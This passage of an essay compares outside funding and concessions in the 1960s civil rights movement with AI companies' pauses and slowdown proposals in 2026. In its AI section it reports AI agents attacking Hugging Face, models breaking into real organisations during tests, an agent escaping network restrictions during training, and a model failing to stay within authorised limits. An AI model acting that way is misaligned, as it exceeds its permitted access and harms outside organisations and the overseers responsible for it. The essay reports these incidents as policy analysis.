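Haines's 1984 article, *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights*, examined outside funding of civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. Morgan lists individuals, churches, unions, foundations, corporations and the government among the donors. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total rose sharply in the 1960s, but SNCC and CORE received less after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had made white donors more willing to support the moderates.

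The growth was very uneven. University of Wisconsin's *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of course slides, charts the annual income of all seven groups. The chart's scale runs to $16 million with the Urban League included, but only $3.5 million without it. At its peak the League may have received more than the other six combined, so a rise in "moderate" income could largely reflect one organisation's success.

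Other causes could explain the same pattern. The moderates' income began to rise nine years before the slogan "Black Power" became famous in 1966, so the early growth could have come from sympathy for peaceful protesters. Some donors probably moved their gifts from SNCC and CORE to safer groups, which would have helped the moderates without adding to the movement's total income. The Urban League also offered job training and similar services just as the federal government began paying for them through its War on Poverty.

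The files of the Ford Foundation, then the richest in the world, show donors' motives more clearly. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, grants relating to black Americans rose from 2.5% of Ford's domestic programme spending in 1965 to 40% in 1970. In 1965 Christopher Edley, Ford's first black programme officer, surveyed the groups it might support. He argued that Ford should help implement the new Civil Rights Act, but he also hoped to "reduce the dominant role of the man in the street". By 1967, when riots peaked, staff were trying to strengthen moderates as a counterweight to Black Power. Fear of radicals was evidently one motive for the grants, though not the only one.

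The Ford Foundation gave the Urban League nearly $2.5 million in three grants in 1966, and by 1970 was giving it just over $4 million a year. CORE's Cleveland chapter received a one-time grant of $475,000, SCLC received one of $230,000, and SNCC received nothing. Ford drew criticism despite its caution. CORE spent part of its grant registering black voters in Cleveland, which elected a black mayor a few months later, and in 1969 a congressional committee questioned Ford's president about the registration drive. Ford then concentrated on funding civil rights lawsuits.

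In a 1986 study, J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared newspaper reports of protests and riots with the dates of donations. According to the University of Wisconsin slides summarising the study, outside money followed protest. The money went mostly to moderate organisations, especially after the mid-1960s, and declined after 1973, when disruption had already fallen. Jenkins and Eckert thought the funding "channeled" organisations in more moderate directions. But they also found donors who knowingly supported militants, and they did not think the funding had distracted the movement from Black Power.

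Donors can also change what a moderate group works on. Megan Ming Francis's *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) describes how the NAACP's biggest funder in an earlier period moved the organization's agenda from lynching towards education. A study that measured only income would count this funding as a gain for the moderates.

### Voter registration as a substitute for protest

In the spring of 1961, white mobs attacked the Freedom Riders, and President John F. Kennedy came under pressure to protect them. In June his brother Robert, the attorney general, urged the civil rights groups to put less effort into protest and more into registering black voters in the South. *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (Dobson 2014) explains that Robert Kennedy expected registration to provoke less white violence and so relieve the pressure on the president. He also assumed that most of the new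 voters would vote Democratic.

The result was the Voter Education Project, which began in 1962. It offered the groups about $1 million over three years, mainly from four foundations. Both radical and moderate groups could receive the money, which covered a quarter of SNCC's 1962 budget. The Southern Regional Council distributed it, and the attorney general got the tax authorities to approve the arrangement. The administration gave up very little, since the money was private and no law changed.

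The administration gained little relief either. It had offered a small concession in return for calm, but the groups had never agreed to stop protesting, and they continued after taking the money. They also knew the South better than the Kennedys did and expected registration drives to provoke at least as much violence as sit-ins, which would keep the pressure on Washington.

### Birmingham and Kennedy's bill

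King's 1963 campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, followed a short-lived concession. In September 1962, the city's merchants had promised to remove racial signs from their stores, and local black leaders had agreed to suspend demonstrations. A few signs came down but soon went back up. SCLC and its local allies then planned their protests for the Easter shopping season, when a boycott would do the most damage.

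Police arrested Martin Luther King, and several white clergymen called the protests untimely. In *Letter from a Birmingham Jail*, King (1963) replied that direct action aimed to create a crisis serious enough to force negotiation. He described himself as standing between complacent black people and embittered nationalists. If white people dismissed nonviolent protesters as agitators, he wrote, millions of black Americans would turn to nationalism, with frightening results.

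This is how a moderate would argue to a target for a preemptive concession. In terms of the earlier inequality, King was claiming that escalation would be much more likely if white leaders refused than if they conceded. The letter is good evidence of his strategy but poor evidence of its effect, because it was not widely published until after Birmingham's merchants had settled.

On 2 May SCLC began sending schoolchildren to march, and the police used dogs and fire hoses against them in front of television cameras. On 10 May the merchants agreed to desegregate lunch counters and fitting rooms in stages and to hire black sales staff. The next night, bombs exploded at the home of King's brother and at the motel where King had been staying. Black residents rioted, and Kennedy moved troops to bases near the city.

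President Kennedy recorded a White House meeting on 12 May at which officials discussed what to do. Robert Kennedy warned that black Americans around the country might turn to the ideas of the "Black Muslims", meaning the Nation of Islam. He thought they would be less likely to do so if they believed the federal government was on their side. So at least one senior official reasoned as the theory of preemptive concession predicts.

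In February the president had proposed only modest measures on voting, but on 11 June he announced a bill to ban segregation in public facilities. He made a moral case in his televised speech, but also warned that discontent threatened public safety and said it was better to settle the matter in the courts than on the streets. The administration planned the bill's passage with the NAACP and other established groups, and did not negotiate with the Nation of Islam or the rioters.

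The Birmingham marches and the riot were the most important events before Kennedy's speech, and they came so close together that nobody can separate their effects by timing alone. Dobson lists other events of 1963 that increased the pressure on Kennedy, including the murder of Medgar Evers, the NAACP's leader in Mississippi, and the Birmingham church bombing that killed four black girls. Both came too late to explain the announcement, since a gunman shot Evers a few hours after the speech and the bombing was in September.

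### Money and a march in the summer of 1963

In June the philanthropist Stephen Currier proposed the Council for United Civil Rights Leadership to raise money jointly for the main organisations. He invited wealthy donors to breakfasts at a New York hotel, where civil rights leaders took turns to speak. Dobson puts the early pledges at $565,000, but John Lewis, SNCC's chairman, remembered $800,000. The council raised about $1.6 million before it disbanded in 1966.

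Jack Greenberg, who directed the Legal Defense Fund, recalled that many of these donors had known almost nothing about the conditions black Americans faced. He connected the first breakfast with the murder of Evers and the Birmingham bombs. Sympathy therefore seems a more likely motive than fear of black radicals, at least for these gifts.

The division of the money also complicates Haines's interpretation. Roy Wilkins, the head of the NAACP, was mainly responsible for a formula that gave each group a share based on its existing budget. By Lewis's account, SNCC got $15,000 and every other group at least $100,000. The moderates did so well partly because their groups were already larger and one of their leaders had designed the formula. Haines's figures don't show whether moderates received more for reasons like these or because donors preferred them.

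The same leaders were planning a march on Washington for 28 August. Kennedy met them on 22 June and tried to dissuade them, because he feared disorder would turn members of Congress against the bill. A. Philip Randolph, the union leader who had proposed the march, replied that black people were already in the streets. The administration then decided to cooperate. The organisers had dropped early ideas of civil disobedience at the Capitol, and on the day they persuaded Lewis to tone down his speech. About 250,000 people marched peacefully, and Kennedy received the leaders afterwards.

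That November, Malcolm X claimed that white donors had paid the leaders to take over the march and tame it. The fundraising and planning did involve the same people in the same weeks. But Lewis, whose group, SNCC, had the least reason to defend the arrangement, said the conditions it had feared never appeared. The march brought its leaders recognition rather than new policy. In the autumn a House committee added a ban on job discrimination, one of the marchers' demands, to the bill, but the NAACP had been lobbying for such a law for years.

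After Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, Lyndon Johnson made the bill his first priority and worked closely with civil rights leaders to persuade undecided members of Congress. He signed it as the Civil Rights Act on 2 July 1964.

### Two seats for Mississippi

Johnson was less accommodating at the Democratic Party's convention that August. Mississippi's official party excluded black voters, so SNCC and its allies had organised the Mississippi Freedom Democratic Party, which sent 68 delegates to claim the state's seats. Johnson feared that seating them would make other Southern delegations walk out and would lose him Southern states in November.

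President Johnson's representatives offered the Freedom Democrats two seats, chose who would fill them, and promised that the party would reject segregated delegations from 1968. Wilkins and other established leaders favoured accepting the offer, but the delegates voted it down. Many SNCC members concluded that white liberals would abandon them whenever helping them threatened the liberals' own interests.

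Johnson controlled the convention and could have seated the whole group, but he thought he would lose too much by doing so. The established leaders were respectable partners, but they had little standing with delegates who had risked their lives to register voters. The offer therefore failed to settle the dispute and probably made SNCC more radical. It still achieved more than it first appeared to, because in 1968 the party kept its promise and seated an integrated Mississippi delegation.

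### Selma and the Voting Rights Act

By the end of 1964 Johnson had asked the Justice Department to draft a voting rights law, but he doubted that Congress was ready for another civil rights bill. In a telephone call on 15 January 1965, he encouraged King to find the worst cases of voting discrimination and publicise them. SCLC had already begun a campaign in Selma, Alabama. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) notes that SCLC chose Selma partly because the town was near television stations in Montgomery.

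Malcolm X visited Selma in February. In a remark that Haines quotes, he said he had come to make King's job easier by letting white people see the alternative. The remark shows that he understood the radical flank effect. Assassins killed him later that month. On 7 March, state troopers and local lawmen beat marchers on a bridge in front of cameras. Eight days later, Johnson asked Congress for a voting rights law. He also sent troops to protect the march from Selma to Montgomery that began on 21 March. His immediate worry was more white violence, and he dealt mainly with King and congressional leaders.

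The Voting Rights Act, which Johnson signed on 6 August, suspended literacy tests in much of the South and allowed federal officials to register voters. It was probably the movement's largest gain, but it is harder to see how radicals more militant than King contributed to it than it is in Birmingham. Johnson was already willing to act, and the marches and the attacks on the marchers helped persuade Congress.

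### Fewer laws after 1965

On 11 August 1965, five days after Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act, a riot began in Watts, a black district of Los Angeles, in which 34 people died. The next summer, SNCC's new chairman, Stokely Carmichael, made "Black Power" a national slogan. If a stronger radical threat were enough to help moderates, they should have won more in the following years.

In 1966 Johnson proposed a civil rights bill whose most disputed part banned racial discrimination in housing. The House weakened this part and passed the bill in August. Southern senators then used a filibuster, which allowed them to prevent a final vote unless two-thirds of the senators voting agreed to end debate. The votes on the decade's four main bills were close to that threshold:

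| Bill | For ending debate | Against | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights, 1964 | 71 | 29 | 67 | Became law |
| Voting rights, 1965 | 70 | 30 | 67 | Became law |
| Civil rights, 1966 | 54 | 42 | 64 | Failed |
| Fair housing, 1968 | 65 | 32 | 65 | Became law |

After riots in Newark and Detroit in July 1967, Johnson appointed a commission that was chaired by Illinois governor Otto Kerner and included Wilkins. Its report, published at the end of February 1968, blamed white racism for the conditions behind the riots. It proposed two million new jobs within three years, six million homes within five, and a national fair housing law. Johnson was already paying for the Vietnam War, and he largely ignored the report. The moderates had gained a seat on the commission, but they got very little of the spending it recommended.

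The fair housing law is the best evidence for a radical flank effect after 1965. The Senate voted to end debate on 4 March 1968, with no votes to spare. The bill was still in the House when King was assassinated on 4 April and riots broke out in more than 100 cities. The House passed it on 10 April, and Johnson signed it the next day.

The riots may have hurried the House vote on the Civil Rights Act of 1968, but the Senate vote, which was harder to win, had come a month earlier. King's murder also created sympathy as the riots created fear. The law gave the housing department little power beyond trying to conciliate complaints. It also made it a federal crime to cross state lines to incite a riot, so Congress punished radicals in the same law that granted an old demand of the moderates.

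### Which premises changed

The government's capacity to pass civil rights laws changed less than its results suggest. The 1966 civil rights bill failed in the same Congress that had passed the Voting Rights Act, before the Democrats lost 47 House seats that November. The government's capacity to spend changed more, because the Vietnam War competed for money with the jobs and housing that the Kerner Commission wanted, which would have cost far more than a ban on segregated restaurants.

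Federal politicians' willingness to make concessions changed most. A Northern senator could vote to desegregate Mississippi with little effect on his own voters, whereas fair housing laws applied to their neighbourhoods. The movement was also asking for more. According to *Beyond Civil Rights*, King was organising the Poor People's Campaign early in 1968 to make the government do more about unemployment and poverty.

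In the polls that Wasow collected, the share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963. By August 1967, about 41% named crime, riots and similar problems of "social control". A politician considering a concession to black leaders in 1967 therefore faced voters who were much more worried about order.

Wasow also estimated how black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 affected votes. He counted a protest as nonviolent if the demonstrators stayed peaceful, even if police attacked them. Democratic presidential candidates won a larger share of the vote in counties near nonviolent protests, by 1.6–2.5% according to PoliSciData's summary of the article. Violence by protesters moved news coverage and political speech towards social control.

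Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after King's murder, to estimate how riots affected voting. Simply comparing places with and without riots would be misleading, because those places differed in other ways. Rain keeps people indoors, but it should not otherwise affect how they vote seven months later. From the differences in rioting caused by the weather, he estimated that violent protest moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. That shift would have been enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency at the upper end of the range, but perhaps not at the lower end.

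The method works only if rain has no other connection with the vote, which is hard to guarantee because wet and dry counties tend to lie in different regions. Ryan Enos, a political scientist whose research on the 1992 Los Angeles riot found a liberal shift on some local ballot measures, warns against applying the 1960s results to later protests. He told the journalist Daniela Blei that the 1960s riots were far more destructive and happened when racial tension was near its peak for the century.

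Chenoweth and Schock cite earlier scholars who argued that Black Power made the public more accepting of integration and nonviolent protest. This could be true even if Wasow is right, because a white voter might come to prefer King to Carmichael and still vote for the candidate who promised to stop the riots.

The NAACP and the Urban League remained available as partners after 1965, and the League was richer than ever. But both had weak standing among the young people most likely to riot. SCLC had a similar problem. Bryant George, a Ford programme officer who attended its training conference in Miami in February 1968, thought the older participants could not reach a generation aged 16 to 30 that was "completely in-rebellion".

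It had also become harder to promise that concessions would end unrest. Desegregating a lunch counter ended the sit-ins there, but nobody knew which law would prevent a riot in Detroit. Watts had begun just after the government made its largest concession, and many politicians presumably concluded that further concessions would not bring calm either. In the inequality, this means they saw the chance of escalation as about the same whether or not they conceded.

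Spending followed a different pattern from legislation. Some studies in Wasow's review of earlier research found that welfare spending rose after riots, though others found methodological problems or no effect. Spending on police often rose too. Ford and other private donors were giving more to moderates in these years. Donors could respond to riots by giving money, while members of Congress had to answer to voters who were angry about the riots. Haines's findings about income and Wasow's findings about votes are therefore compatible.

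### Other explanations for the laws

Television pictures of white violence explain much of what happened in Birmingham and Selma, even without fear of black radicals. Selma is the clearest case, because it produced the strongest law with the least apparent help from a more radical flank. But televised violence was not always enough. In August 1966 white crowds in Chicago threw rocks at King and others marching for fair housing, and the Senate let the housing bill die the following month. That law would have affected northern voters themselves, which again suggests that concessions depend on how much elites stand to lose by making them.

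The Cold War gave presidents another reason to act. The legal historian Mary Dudziak argues in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) that segregation embarrassed the United States as it competed with the Soviet Union for influence in Africa and Asia. Dobson reports that when abroad, Kennedy and his officials regularly faced hostile questions about segregation. This pressure helps explain why presidents cared, but it had existed since the 1940s, so it cannot by itself explain why Kennedy acted in June 1963. Protests gave foreign reporters events to cover. Dudziak also argues that after the new laws passed, the Vietnam War replaced segregation as the main source of damage to America's reputation, which may be another reason federal willingness to make concessions fell.

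Large Democratic majorities helped in 1965, but they do not fully explain the outcome, since the same Congress rejected the 1966 bill. Party totals were also a poor guide to these votes, because most Southern Democrats opposed civil rights and every bill needed Republican support to end a filibuster.

The most difficult rival explanation for a theory of radical flanks is that the moderates' own disruption won the concessions. Jacobin's *How Local Civil Rights Protests Produced an Increase in War on Poverty* (2020) describes a study in which counties with an active civil rights movement received almost 50% more War on Poverty spending than other counties. Organised communities may also have been better at applying for grants, so protest need not account for the whole difference. But if pressure from ordinary civil rights groups could produce results like this, pressure from more radical groups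 accounts for less of what the government conceded.

How well the concessions of the 1960s support a positive radical flank effect depends on whether King counts as a radical or a moderate. If he counts as a radical, Birmingham and Selma are strong examples, because his campaigns turned old NAACP demands into law. But if he was a moderate, the moderates supplied most of the pressure themselves, and the radicals' contribution was largely the fear that Robert Kennedy expressed after the Birmingham riot.

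## Whether competing AI companies can concede alone

When Congress banned segregated restaurants in 1964, no owner had to fear that white customers would leave for a segregated rival. No such law protects companies that campaigners ask to slow down AI development, and these companies expect whoever slows first to fall behind. The race constraint is the loss a company or state expects if it slows down while its rivals do not. It is part of the concession cost, but rivals could remove it by slowing down too.

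### Two games

Suppose two companies each choose whether to stop developing stronger AI or keep racing, without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below show what each outcome is worth to one company, and its rival faces the same numbers. In a prisoner's dilemma they look like this:

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company stops** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 4 | 1 |

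A company's payoff is 1 higher if it races than if it stops, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both stopped.

An assurance game swaps two of the numbers:

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company stops** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 3 | 1 |

The company now wants to stop if its rival stops and to race if its rival races, so its choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. If *p* is the chance that the rival stops, stopping is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so stopping is better when *p* is above one half. If stopping alone would ruin the company, and so was worth −6 instead of 0, the company would have to be more than 87.5% sure that its rival would stop. Having more rivals makes stopping riskier. If each of four rivals had an independent 80% chance of stopping, the chance that all four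 would stop would be only about 41%.

A conditional pause is a promise to stop developing stronger AI models if the other major developers credibly stop too. In the assurance game, a company does better to keep this promise once its rival stops. In the prisoner's dilemma, it does better to break the promise, so its rival has no reason to believe it. A penalty that took 2 from a company's payoff whenever it raced would make stopping the better choice in either table, whatever its rival did. Fear of later retaliation can also lead companies to keep the promise, but not if a single hidden breach could give one of them a permanent lead.

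In a prisoner's dilemma, a company acting alone will make only those concessions from which it gains more than it loses, for example through easier recruitment or fewer accidents. In an assurance game it can make bigger concessions, provided it can check what its rivals are doing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make verification a key part of their proposed agreement between states to halt dangerous AI development, because they assume the parties would not trust each other.

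The two tables differ in whether winning the race alone is better than stopping together. A company confident that it can build very powerful AI safely has more reason to want to win than one that fears losing control of its own models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the worry about authoritarian states would disappear if everybody stopped. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties.

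So a complete stop does not look like an assurance game for Anthropic, at least judging by what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said. Slowing down might be one, since Amodei wants the industry to do it together. Mentat reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed a way for companies and governments to coordinate a slowdown, and said it would join if its rivals verifiably did. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, dismisses this as a promise Anthropic will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse.

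Amodei's first essay on pacing, published on 12 September 2026, won support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed with it. The endorsements do not show which game the companies are in, because even a company in a prisoner's dilemma gains if it persuades its rivals to slow down.

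### What each concession costs

"Stop" and "race" are the extremes, and most demands on AI companies fall between them. This is a rough ranking from the least to the most costly in competitive terms:

| Concession | What the company loses | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing information | Staff time, and any details rivals can copy | Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models |
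| Admitting evaluators | More staff time, and some risk of leaks | An outside group's eleven-week study of Anthropic |
| Delaying a release | Sales and customers | Anthropic's Mythos model, held back from February to June |
| Pausing a training run | Part of its technical lead | Anthropic's delay to its next model |
| Halting capability work | Its place among the leading developers, if the halt lasts | OpenAI's broad pause in September came closest |

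Publishing information that competitors can use can hurt a company more than showing it to an evaluator who has agreed to keep it secret. Anthropic let the evaluators see a great deal of internal data but blacked out much of it in the evaluators' published report. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons could be sincere, and either would lead to the same redactions.

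A company gives up less by delaying a release than by pausing a training run, because its staff can keep using the unreleased model, including for research on the next one. But Amodei said that holding back Mythos probably used up much of a lead of several months, so even a release delay can be a significant sacrifice.

Anthropic has also begun to limit this internal use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it says it would accept if its rivals were bound too. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors.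 Amodei has called the 14 days an experiment that Anthropic may extend, so the gap only roughly indicates how strongly the race constrains the company.

### Policies, investors and competition law

The companies' own rules are the clearest evidence that they find it hard to act alone. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more dangerous. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic dropped that pledge in the February 2026 version and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

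OpenAI's equivalent document, the Preparedness Framework, has had a related clause since April 2025. It lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promises to confirm that the risks have changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. The clause concerns safeguards more than speed, but it allows one careless company to lower the standard for others.

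Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion in what UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes as the largest stock offering in history. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports another warning, that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar measures. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would admit evaluators on its own but considered the rest of its pacing plan pointless unless the whole industry took part.

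Risk warnings are weak evidence of what managers would do, since companies list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, who studies stock offerings at the University of Florida, saying that such long lists are common.

Other facts in the prospectus suggest that Anthropic has some freedom. By thezvi's account, the company had $131 billion on hand, and its founders hold a special class of share that lets them largely run it indefinitely. Its shares rose on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the training delay. Tech Trenches notes that an index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it. The rise is therefore not proof that investors welcomed the delay, though they evidently didn't panic.

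Competition law is a different obstacle, because a joint agreement among rivals to slow down might count as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of the same article. The article also cites an argument by the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti that a slowdown would suit the companies, since each new model costs more to build and investors would see a clearer route to profit. If he is right, competition authorities would have good reason to worry about a joint slowdown.

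This law allows a company to pause by itself but makes it harder for companies to give each other the assurance that would make pausing safe. A statute requiring everyone to slow down would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a private agreement.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

Despite all this, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted work several times in 2026 without waiting for their rivals:

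| Company and month | What it stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of some training on models meant for release, plus a hold on its largest planned training run | The July attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and concern about the dangers of its newest model |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, and for several weeks some higher-risk training | Probably its models' break-ins at three real organisations during badly configured tests |
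| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models | An agent that escaped internet restrictions during training |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| Anthropic, November | The main training of its next model, for at least six weeks | A decision to raise its security and safety standards |

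In August OpenAI said that the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company used a two-week pause in reinforcement learning to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August.

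Accounts of the September pause differ. The Press Trust of India, following OpenAI's report, traced it to an agent that got past a network filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra a few days later.

These halts show that a leading developer can stop important work for weeks and remain a leading developer. They are weaker evidence about whether it would do so to satisfy critics. After an accident, continuing the work risks further break-ins, lawsuits and investigations. For a few weeks, those risks can outweigh the pressure to keep up with rivals, so a company may gain from pausing even if its rivals do not.

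Anthropic's November delay is a better test because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. He postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported the announcement for Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is a lot when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; it would be half of a three-month lead.

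The real loss is probably smaller. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would recover some of the lost time. Anthropic also released new versions of two models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November. Part of the delay was meant to protect Anthropic's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which served its commercial interests because a rival with stolen weights could catch up at once.

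However, Anthropic made sacrifices beyond the delay. UA.News reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was transferring more than 100 other employees. It also fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

As Tech Trenches complains, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training starts. But the company's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in October, and a false statement there could have exposed Anthropic to legal action, so even Tech Trenches believes the company moved something. The early disclosure also means Anthropic made the decision before it listed, so the delay is no guide to what it will do once it has public shareholders.

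### Twice the pace during a call to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei asked the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed three steps: companies would admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees); democratic governments and industry would jointly control the pace of development; and the United States would seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI followed.

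While he was making this appeal, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, were studying how fast his own company's AI research was progressing. They worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

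The estimate is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR's team was not unanimous. The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests of AI ability into one score. Scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

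Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than other developers do.

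METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it called this substantially uncertain too. Staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but faster individual work does not translate directly into faster progress, because an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait days for computers. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but said it might have missed one.

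Readers also have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration.

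METR's finding does not establish that Anthropic was being hypocritical. The study compared a whole year with the period before it, and most of that year came before the September essay. It also ended before the November delay, so it cannot show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards. A company campaigning for a joint slowdown would keep racing in the meantime whether it would slow only if its rivals did, or had no intention of slowing and hoped to restrain the others.

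The finding does affect how much progress a company loses by pausing. If Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, a six-week pause loses about twelve weeks of progress at the old rate. The race constraint therefore grows as AI speeds up research, making it harder each year for a company to act alone. Faster progress could also make companies more afraid of losing control of what they build. That would lower the value of winning alone and move them closer to an assurance game.

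### Where "cannot" becomes "will not"

Whether an AI company is unable or unwilling to concede depends on which concession in the ranking is at issue, judging by the same questions applied to Southern stores and Northern Irish ministers. AI companies have already given evaluators access, delayed releases and paused training for weeks when they saw a reason to, so a leading developer that says it cannot do these things is choosing not to.

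Longer pauses are harder to judge. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and the lead among American companies at a few months at most. If these figures are right, a leading company could delay for several weeks without losing its lead, and for longer if all the American companies took part. The figures therefore do not justify refusing every delay. A company that paused alone for six months would probably lose its lead, but that would not necessarily put it out of business.

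An open-ended halt to capability work might well put a company out of business. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, by thezvi's estimate, about six times the cash it holds. Its revenue depends largely on customers' use of its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so falling behind could leave it unable to pay. Anthropic took on these commitments voluntarily, and they reduce its capacity to concede while they last.

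Support for a rule that would bind competitors is the most revealing sign of a company's willingness to concede, and Anthropic's record on it is mixed. In November Amodei proposed a federal law with risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before new models help build their successors, and limits on the pace of the most advanced development. The draft bill Anthropic was showing congressional staff in October was much weaker. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic policy official said within days that the company would revise that part. The November proposal had no bill text or sponsor, so Anthropic has yet to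 show that it will put political effort into the stronger version.

OpenAI was vaguer. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to prove its safeguards worked at one level before moving to the next. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, than lose control of it, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. They set no threshold or deadline and named nobody to enforce the limits. OpenAI suggested measuring intelligence by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate this differently. Until they agree on a measure, no company can be sure that its rivals are keeping to a limit.

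Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its training delay if it is not satisfied with its security and safety work by January. Extending the delay after a rival had released a stronger model would be much better evidence that Anthropic will accept falling behind its competitors than a six-week delay it chose while the leading companies were closely matched.

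## Employees as a channel for concessions inside AI companies

Many Anthropic employees presumably know when the company had planned to train its next model, which outsiders cannot check. Employees can see what their company could do differently, already talk to the people who decide, and can harm the company by leaving. In the McDonald's case one group applied the pressure and another made the deal, but staff could in principle do both.

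### What insiders know and what they depend on

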